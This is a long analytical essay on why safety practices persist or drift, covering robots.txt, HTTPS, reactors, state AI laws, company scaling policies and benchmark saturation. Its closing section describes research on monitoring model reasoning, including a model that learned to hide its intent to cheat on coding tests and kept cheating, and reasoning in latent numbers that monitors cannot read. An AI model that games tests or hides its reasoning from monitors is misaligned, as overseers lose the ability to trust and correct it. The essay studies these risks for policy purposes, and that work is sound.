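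Websites can make a similar request of crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. Since the 1990s, site owners have been able to do this by publishing a plain text file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers should leave alone. The file does not block crawlers, which can ignore it or never read it.

Search engines had good reasons to follow the convention, because they depended on sites letting them in, and the sites received visitors in return. A company that collects text to train an AI model, or to answer users' questions directly, may send few visitors back. Site owners therefore have more reason to refuse, and the AI company has more to gain by ignoring the refusal. The same file now protects sites less than it used to, which is another example of drift.

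Compliance with robots.txt among AI crawlers is hard to measure. A site owner can compare the file with the server's log, but the log identifies crawlers only by the names they give themselves. Crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers aren't counted, so the measured share of requests that break the rules is likely too low. However, some companies that publish these figures sell tools for blocking crawlers and profit when the problem looks serious. There is also disagreement about crawlers that fetch a single page at a user's request, because some operators argue that robots.txt was never meant for such requests.

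Site owners can replace the request with a barrier by refusing connections from known crawlers or requiring a login. This lets them shut crawlers out themselves, but they must pay for it, and the barrier may also keep out search engines and readers. Small sites depended most on the voluntary convention and are least able to pay for a barrier.

### Encrypted web pages

HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, keeps someone on the same network from reading or altering what passes between a browser and a website. For years many sites used it only for passwords and payments, because certificates cost money, setup took effort, and most of the benefit went to visitors.

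Browser makers made encryption more common by penalising sites that lacked it. They labelled unencrypted pages "not secure" and blocked them from using some features, including the newest ones and access to the visitor's location. If a site's certificate was faulty, the browser showed a full-page warning before letting the visitor through. Sites that ignored Do Not Track faced no penalty.

Compliance also became cheaper and easier. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, issues free certificates that sites can renew automatically. Once a site has set this up, dropping encryption saves almost nothing. Visitors normally don't have to do anything either, unlike drivers of cars with an interlock.

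The penalty worked because browsers check every connection and a few companies make nearly all browsers. The practice therefore depends on those companies continuing to agree about it. The check also does not show that a site is honest. Encryption only protects the connection, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate.

### Light-water reactors and the safety work around them

Sometimes a product is locked in and its safeguards have to fit it. For example, Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes the light-water reactor's dominance of nuclear power largely to its early start. Because the design was dominant, much of the later work on reactor safety went into making it safer.

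Ordinary water cools the fuel in these reactors and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The fuel continues to give off heat through radioactive decay after the reaction stops, so it can melt if the water drains away. Designers therefore added emergency systems to pump in more water and, in most Western plants, a strong containment building to hold in radioactive material if the pumps fail. Other types of reactor need different safeguards, since some heat up more slowly when cooling stops.

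Utilities committed to light-water reactors before they knew what the plants would cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes how two manufacturers sold 14 early plants as complete packages at a heavy loss. Those low prices, along with optimistic assumptions about large plants, led many utilities to underestimate the cost and order more plants without the same protection. Utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today before they had reliable figures on construction and operation. Puffert notes that David had warned in 1987 of this danger, that lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths.

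Reactor safeguards are better protected than the interlock. A utility needs a licence to run the plant, and in the United States a regulator can shut it down if required safety systems are missing. However, operators still have the authority to override a safeguard. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but operators cut back the water because their instruments misled them into thinking there was too much in the system, and part of the core melted.

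### How the cases compare

| Safeguard | Separable from the product? | Who could remove or ignore it | Who bore the cost | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition interlock | Yes | Owners, dealers after 1974, Congress | Drivers | The car, until someone disconnected it |
| Wearing a belt, under state laws | Yes | Drivers, at the risk of a fine | Drivers | Police |
| Do Not Track | Yes | Websites | Websites | Nobody with power to act |
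| Global Privacy Control | Yes | Websites, at the risk of a penalty | Websites | Regulators, in some states |
| Robots.txt | Yes | Crawler operators | Crawler operators | Site owners, from their logs |
| Web encryption | Yes, but at a loss of visitors and features | Websites | Websites, at a falling cost | Browsers |
| Reactor emergency cooling | Not legally | Operators, during an accident | Utilities and their customers | Regulators |

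Nearly all of these safeguards could be separated from the product, yet people kept using some of them. Those safeguards had a checker who could impose a loss, and the people who bore the burden of the safeguard could not easily dismiss that checker. The interlock did not meet the second condition, because its checker was part of a car that belonged to the person being checked.

Price and comfort also matter, and the table cannot separate their effects from that of enforcement. Web encryption became cheap at about the time browsers began to penalise sites without it. Seat belt laws spread after belts had become more comfortable and more people accepted that they saved lives.

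### What the critics of lock-in would answer

Liebowitz and Margolis could accept most of this history without accepting that it shows harmful lock-in. Drivers disliked the interlock, found it easy to disable and persuaded Congress to drop it, so nobody was stuck with it. Liebowitz and Margolis would count the drivers' annoyance as a real harm. That is fair, but a full assessment would also need an estimate of the lives that higher belt use would have saved. Ford's statement gives no such estimate and objects instead to government intrusion.

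They would probably say the seat belt survived because people tend to keep a cheap device that saves lives. This explanation works better for 2025 than for 1978, when most people had belts and did not use them. Web encryption fits their view well. Browser makers benefited when people trusted the web, and they could coordinate millions of sites that had little reason to adopt encryption first.

The critics have a strong reply in the case of reactors. The missing cost data suggests that utilities could not have known of a better choice, so this was second-degree path dependence at most.

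The eight-second reminder is the hardest case for the critics. NHTSA knew by 1976 that it was ineffective, and was free to require a better design that it already had. This looks like a third-degree error, although someone would still have to show that the benefit exceeded the cost to carmakers and drivers. The critics could point out that some carmakers voluntarily fitted stronger reminders, which is the kind of private remedy they expect. NHTSA confirmed in its 2026 rule that these systems exist, and part of the carmakers' complaint was that they would have to redesign them.

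Puffert raises the question of who wins and who loses, which the three degrees leave out because they concern only the total gain or loss. He has competing firms in mind, but the same question arises with safeguards. Do Not Track might have been worth more to users than it cost websites in total, but each website would still have lost money by honouring it while its rivals did not.

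## Do laws and published standards hold a safety practice in place?

A law that requires every company to maintain a costly safeguard can protect those that comply from rivals that would otherwise ignore it. But legislators can repeal a law, as Congress did with the seat-belt interlock requirement, or leave a useless one in force for decades. Whether an AI safety law would last depends partly on what keeps laws in force generally.

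### Why rules might defend themselves

The best-known argument that rules entrench themselves comes from Pierson, who applied increasing returns to politics. People can usually replace a product they dislike, but a law binds them even if they dislike it, so they adapt. Firms hire staff who know the rule, officials make careers of administering it, and groups that benefit from it organise. All of them would lose something if the rule changed, so it becomes harder to change over time. Pierson cites the economist Douglass North's observation that if a country's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

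Organisations that defend a rule also have increasing returns. Founding a lobby takes money and effort, and people join when they expect others to join, so an existing lobby has an advantage over a new one. Pierson cites Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that size for at least fifty years. This is evidence that large organisations last, but it doesn't show that the rules they support last too.

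Pierson gives three reasons why a bad rule is harder to escape than a bad product:

- No rival institution takes over the "customers" of one that performs badly.
- The results of a policy are hard to measure, so people learn slowly from mistakes.
- Politicians bear the cost of a change now, while their successors get the benefit. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on what he called "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

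Legislators also make some rules hard to change on purpose, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that owners and investors would steer a market away from a costly mistake. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a better institution and charge everyone who lives under it. Governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with metric units. Pierson thinks this works mainly where switching is cheap and the difficulty is getting everyone to move together.

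Short political horizons discourage politicians from reforming existing safety rules, but they also make it tempting to drop a safeguard whose burdens are visible today and whose benefits may come in twenty years. People can organise against a rule as well as for it. The interlock annoyed millions of drivers, and few people earned a living from it. Pierson's argument is therefore most encouraging for rules that give somebody paid work. However, it is a theoretical argument with illustrations and includes no estimate of how long rules last.

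### Laws decided by close votes

To measure whether policies persist because they passed, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 that American states had put to a referendum since 1900, where the result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 percent. He used close votes because popular ideas are more likely both to pass and to survive, which would bias a comparison of all laws with all failed proposals. A measure that won 50.5 percent had about the same support as one that won 49.5 percent, so a large difference in what happened to them later is probably due to the vote itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

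A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force. Just under 40 percent of those that barely failed were also in force, because voters or legislators had adopted them later, mostly within the first few decades. On the simplest reading, four policies in ten would have been in force whatever the vote, two would not, and the vote decided the other four. The gap between the two groups was already about this large after twenty years. In Arthur's terms, a few thousand ballots often changed the outcome of the process, not only its timing.

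The pattern was similar for measures of different subjects, political leanings and importance. Smaller samples of laws made by legislatures, and of referendums outside the United States, gave similar results. Policies that politicians can negotiate up or down were an exception. Bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so a defeat mattered less.

The hundred-year figure can only come from votes held in the early twentieth century, on subjects very different from AI. Freitas-Groff suggests that technical change may make some policies obsolete long before anyone repeals them. He also measured whether a policy, or a version of it, was on the books, not whether it worked, so the eight-second seat-belt reminder would count as a policy that persisted.

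His explanation for the persistence differs from Pierson's. His data best fitted the explanation that people stop paying attention after a vote. Interest in a question is unusually high during a referendum and then falls, so nobody takes the trouble to reverse the result. Policies that were likely to attract more interest after the vote were less likely to last. He found no evidence that policies created their own support or that people changed their minds after a vote.

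If Pierson is right, an AI safety law gains defenders as auditors, officials and compliance staff come to depend on it. If Freitas-Groff is right, the law lasts mainly while few people care to change it, and AI laws could get more attention every year as the industry grows. In that case, his average would overstate how long they last. It may be a better guide for provisions that draw little attention, such as a duty to file a form.

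### How company frameworks became a legal form

Freitas-Groff guesses that company policies are less durable than laws, though he is very unsure. In AI safety, one kind of company policy later became law. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would add if a model had them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. No law required these documents at the time, and companies have since loosened some of their commitments.

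California's first attempt at legislation, SB 1047 of 2024, would have set up a regulatory framework for the most powerful models, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53, which carried out the group's recommendations, was much narrower, and the analysis called its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025. Freitas-Groff found the same pattern in Congress, where failed bills return in a weaker form.

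The new law made an existing industry practice a legal requirement. According to its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently. The law therefore requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The term covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a certain amount of computing and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

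Other states then copied California. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it later amended, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's legal guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on the same core template. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois Act "modeled in significant part" on the other two.

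The template offers legislatures increasing returns. A state that copies it saves drafting work, and developers object less to a law they already comply with elsewhere. A fourth state would therefore have reason to use the template even if it would otherwise have designed something else. California and Illinois have also barred their cities and counties from regulating the subject, which removes one place where someone might have tried a different design.

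The European Union produced a similar document in a different way. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out those duties. The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to writing a safety and security framework, following it and submitting it to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

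Legislators have also tried to connect the two systems. Under a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could meet one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56. Such a clause would work like a converter between electrical systems, so a company would not have to do the same work twice.

### What the laws fix and what they leave open

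California's law requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and handles incidents. A single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a "system card", the report that many companies already publish with a model.

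The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, using thresholds that the developer sets itself. Two companies could therefore both comply, one with strict thresholds and the other with lax ones. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result would make a model too dangerous to release. It requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire any.

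A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could relax a rule and explain the decision up to a month later. The law requires companies to announce changes they could previously have made quietly, such as dropping a test. It therefore protects mostly against a practice lapsing without outsiders noticing, and much less against a company that is willing to end the practice and explain why.

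The laws and the European code compare as follows:

| Text | What the developer must disclose | Must it follow its own framework? | Outside check | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The framework and model reports to the AI Office, and summaries to the public where needed | Yes, if it has signed | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The framework, with reasons given to the AI Office |
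| California SB 53 | The framework and a risk summary for each new model, to the public | Yes | None required | The framework, with reasons published within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | No yearly audit | Largely as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus the auditor's findings | Yes | A yearly independent audit | As in California |

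The penalties are small for companies of this size. In California, a court can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. The laboratory in the earlier example, which gained $2 million by skipping a test, would still have gained $1 million after paying the maximum once. However, one decision might count as several violations, and a public court case could cost more than the fine.

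California's law makes violations more likely to be discovered. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text before final passage, barred auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to the result. Under that version,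 auditors would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer had substantially complied.

An auditor of this kind can find that a company ignored its own framework, but has no mandate to fail a company because the framework is weak. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. But auditing firms would have a commercial reason to oppose repeal. Pierson's argument depends on defenders of this kind, and the interlock had none.

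The engrossed bill also required developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable form, so that others could check claims about a model more easily. It did not name a format, so whichever one the first few companies use could become the standard without anyone having chosen it. Later summaries could then omit whatever that format leaves out.

A single federal statute could displace all three state laws, and California's gives way wherever federal law overrides it. As Pierson points out, laws are hard to change, and this protects the state rules for now, because a federal statute has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president.

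### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The laws decide which models they cover by the number of calculations used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that requirement, but state legislation still uses the threshold. SB 1047 had already adopted it in 2024, and SB 53 defines a frontier model with the order's phrase, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Illinois uses the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the state's thresholds closely track those of California and New York.

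The order required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans and the results of certain safety tests. That requirement has ended, but a later rule uses the same threshold to determine who must publish a framework.

The range of models that a fixed computing threshold covers can also change over time. If, for illustration, the cost of a calculation halved every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today would cost $10 million in six years, and many more companies could cross the threshold. The revenue test limits the harm, because the heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is more worrying that dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Better methods could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations, and the count includes later training but not the computing that a model uses while it works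 on a task. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to change the law's definitions. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on a count of computing operations is simple and lets developers know in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. The department must also favour any federal definition that serves the law's purposes, so a future federal threshold could replace California's.

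This threshold looks more like a reasonable convention than harmful lock-in. As with driving on the same side of the road, much of the benefit comes from everyone using the same rule, and no one has shown that a different number would have been clearly better. The threshold is not universal. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would face extra duties in Europe but fall outside California's definition. Changing the figure would take an amendment in each state, which is easier than replacing a railway. However, the department can only recommend a change. If it reported that the threshold no longer caught dangerous models and legislators left it alone, the case would start to resemble the third degree of path dependence, an error that people know about and could correct.

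### The case for early technical standards

Laws like these leave the details to others, and technical standards could supply some of them. A technical standard is a written specification of how to do something, such as how to test a product. Private bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish many of them. AI governance researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argue that people concerned about advanced AI should start work on technical standards before governments need them.

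One argument for building standards bodies early starts with how safety rules usually come about in the United States. Specialists in an industry first converge informally on good practice. A standard-setting body then turns some of it into a written standard, through a process meant to include all interested parties. When a government later regulates, it often refers to the existing standard instead of writing its own. International bodies may then harmonise the standards of different countries. If no good standard is ready when a government regulates, lawmakers will use whatever is available or write something themselves. Building a body that can prepare good standards takes years, so waiting until the safety methods are ready would be too late.

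This is an argument for pushing early, much like Arthur's advice to a government with a clear favourite. California's law already requires every framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a new standard could affect company frameworks without a new statute. A written standard also makes a practice easier for newcomers to adopt, because they can follow it instead of working out the details alone. O'Keefe and colleagues add that American law gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they write standards together, which makes writing standards a legally safer way for rivals to cooperate on safety.

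They also list the drawbacks of relying on private bodies:

- Employees of the industry hold many of the seats, so companies may shape the rules in their own favour.
- The process favours uniformity over experiment.
- It is slow, though usually faster than government.
- The public has little say, and a single document can cost hundreds of dollars.

Uniformity is the drawback closest to lock-in. Standards can be updated faster than laws, but a regulation that refers to a standard usually names a particular edition, so the old edition remains the legal requirement until someone changes the regulation. People who test AI models still disagree about how to test them, and in Arthur's model, a funder who does not yet know which option is better has reason to wait.

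In a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, a researcher who had written an earlier report on AI standards agreed with much of this but added that it is hard to influence "the vanguard" through standards. The leading firms develop a practice first, and a standard then raises the minimum by spreading it to everyone else. If the greatest dangers come from the most advanced models, the firms that matter most are the ones a standard is least likely to change, and they may even have written it. The state laws partly avoid this problem because they apply to the leading developers by definition. But as long as those developers choose their own thresholds, the laws hold them only to their own practice.

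An evaluation measures something, such as how many of 200 hacking tasks a model completes, while a standard sets out how people should do a job or what result is acceptable. Even if people agree on the software and settings for the hacking test, they still have to decide whether a score of 40 percent should stop a release. That decision depends on who will have access to the model, which other safeguards are in place and how much risk people will accept.

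Specific tests also become outdated too quickly for the standards process. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro within half a year, and a committee could easily take longer to approve a test as a standard. Procedures stay useful for longer. A standard could require evaluators to record the settings of every run, keep the individual answers, and check that a model being tested for cyberattacks cannot reach the internet. These requirements would still apply if every question in the test were replaced.

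O'Keefe and colleagues propose something similar when they ask for standards at several levels, including standards for organisations. The organisational standards would require a company to make a serious effort to find and fix safety problems, and the company could not conclude that its system was safe just because it had completed a checklist. This would guard against drift better than a fixed list, but it would be harder to enforce, because an auditor can more easily confirm that a checklist is complete than judge whether an effort is serious.

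### The White House Accord

The American federal government has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the signatories are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

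The Accord calls for an outside auditor three years after the first company framework and well before the Illinois audits begin. In Illinois, a large developer that does not hire an auditor in 2028 will face a civil penalty, while a signatory of the Accord risks criticism and perhaps the displeasure of the administration, which may matter a good deal to a company with federal contracts. That pressure depends on who is president, and a successor could drop the Accord without asking Congress, as Trump dropped Biden's order.

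The Accord could still become the basis for something stronger, since company frameworks were also voluntary at first and California wrote them into law two years later. The engrossed Illinois bill lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, but only if that document requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. The Accord would have to add those requirements to qualify. It currently requires nothing, because companies are free to abandon it, so under that wording signing it would not excuse a developer from the Illinois audit.

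## What happens to an embedded practice when competition or the technology changes?

A company can keep its safety policy, its testing software and its published reports after the practice behind them has failed. It may drop the practice openly, or keep it in name while requiring less. A practice can also drift, meaning that its rules stay the same but become less effective as models become more capable. Competition gives companies a reason to drop or weaken a safeguard, since it takes time and money that a rival may not be spending. New technology more often causes drift.

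### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called this a "public commitment". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, the third of which included filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. If a model became dangerous enough to need the next level and Anthropic could not provide it, the company would have to stop.

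Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its third-level protections against weapons misuse, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers.

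Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.

Anthropic says it changed the policy because, if one developer paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted in anticipation of competitive pressure. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest levels alone.

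Whether a company keeps a safety practice can depend on what its rivals do. Suppose a company has publicly pledged to pause for three months, and breaking the pledge would cost it $300 million in lost trust. Pausing would cost it $100 million if its rivals also paused, but $900 million if they carried on and took its customers. The company would keep its pledge if its rivals paused and break it if they didn't. If every company were in this position, none would pause unless the others did too, but they would all pause together.

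A pause, unlike a permission prompt, has increasing returns of its own, because each company that pauses makes it easier for the others to do so. The same effect makes a pause fragile, because each company that refuses makes pausing harder for the rest.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

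Few people seem to have read the footnote that way. A reader replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The post's author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

Much of the surrounding infrastructure survived the rewrite. Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Because the reviewers don't assess results, Anthropic could pass while selling a dangerous model. Anthropic handles legal duties, such as those under California law, in a separate document.

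### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI had already written competition into its rules in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons, and during development as well for a "Critical" one. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it

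- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions limit a race to the bottom between companies that share them, but the least careful company with a dangerous model still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a rival's rate 5. OpenAI could go down to just above 5. The rival could not then use the same clause to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. But a third developer at 2, with no such rule, would let both of them move towards 2.

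The condition about overall risk may not help much in that situation. Once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, a second one adds less risk than the first did, so the condition becomes easier to meet just when safeguards across the industry are failing. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the condition is met. Even without the clause, its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. Competition could therefore influence a decision without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

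OpenAI left some of the strictest rules for later, writing in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was making the update in August 2026, after its model GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A company that waits this long has to write its strictest rules when it already has a valuable model that those rules would restrict.

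### The same threshold with less behind it

Anthropic kept its threshold for AI that automates AI research but cut back the rule's content. Under the earlier policy, a model reached the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own.

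On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

The higher threshold has since become narrower. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, it is crossed only if progress as a whole speeds up. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools made up the difference, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argues that the trend might simply continue in such a case, whereas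 the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement.

This definition affects other duties too. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold, and that label triggers both Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead and the mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Changing the definition can therefore narrow several safeguards without anyone editing them.

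Some of the lost content has reappeared elsewhere. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy did not require one for that model. A regular report is harder to avoid than one that depends on a disputed threshold. However, Anthropic no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It only has to describe the risk and explain why it went ahead.

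In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and new companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek. The index also covers much besides safety, including training data and computing. The scores are therefore some evidence that companies can disclose less while still publishing documents about their models, but weaker evidence of how much any particular safety practice has shrunk.

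### Tests that models have outgrown

METR measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed. The "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

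The problem is a shortage of long tasks. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, and the five longest tasks in a set each take a person 16 hours. If the model completes three of the five, the odds are 3 to 2, which suggests a horizon of 16 × 1.5, or 24 hours. If it completes four, the odds are 4 to 1 and the horizon is 64 hours, so one extra success more than doubles the estimate. METR's real calculation uses every task, but it has the same weakness when a model succeeds at nearly all of them.

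This is a fairly pure case of drift. The harness still runs and the method is the same, but the results are less informative about the best models than they were about earlier ones. METR had expanded the task set as recently as January 2026. Adding much longer tasks takes a lot of labor because people have to do them first. If three people each attempted fifty 40-hour tasks, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about three years for one person working full time.

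METR discloses the limit, so its readers can allow for it. The danger is greater when a rule depends on a test that no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

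A rule can allow for outdated tests by specifying what happens when a result is inconclusive. Anthropic says that it applied the stronger safeguards in such cases. If a developer instead had to prove danger before adding a safeguard, an inconclusive result would leave the model without one.

### Monitoring what a model writes as it reasons

A more basic change in technology could undermine the newer practice of monitoring the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. Developers can have a second AI model read these steps for signs of cheating or deception. If a coding agent writes that it will alter a test so that its faulty program passes, the monitor can flag this before anyone relies on the program.

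Monitoring a model's written reasoning works because the written steps are part of how the model solves the problem. A language model does a fixed amount of internal computation for each word or piece of a word it produces, then reads its own text and continues. When a problem needs more steps than that computation allows, the model must write some of them down, much as a person does with long division. A complicated plan to deceive someone is therefore likely to leave traces in the text, but a simple deception may not, because the model can work it out internally.

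Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that training can remove these traces. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), they studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised it for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. The monitor still ran but flagged less cheating, which could look like an improvement. This gives developers a reason not to train a model directly against its monitor.

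Models might also stop reasoning in words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into text. This could be more efficient, because one choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 64,000. A person or a monitor can read the word but has no direct way to read the numbers.

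*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged developers to measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning and to consider this when deciding how to train it and whether to release it. Researchers from several leading AI companies signed the paper, but its recommendations did not bind their employers.

The companies' own commitments are broader. Anthropic promises to describe its monitoring in its Risk Reports and plans to keep records of all its critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. OpenAI's framework lists effective oversight of a model's actions among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents close monitoring as one layer of protection, alongside sandboxes and tests of the model's behaviour. A developer could keep commitments like these after its models stopped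 reasoning in words, because it could still monitor what the models do, though with less evidence of why they do it.

### Does lock-in to today's models protect this practice?

Today's language models have a large, self-reinforcing lead because developers have built chips, software, training methods and products around them. A completely different design that reasons in another way would start without these advantages, which gives readable reasoning some protection.

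But a developer could change how a model reasons while keeping almost everything else. The same chips can pass numbers instead of text between reasoning steps, and customers would still send and receive text. They might not notice the change, because some companies already show them only a summary of the model's reasoning. Nobody outside the company would have to change anything, whereas typists and offices had to agree on a keyboard. The lock-in is therefore mostly in the hardware and the basic design, and neither depends much on the readable reasoning that makes monitoring possible.

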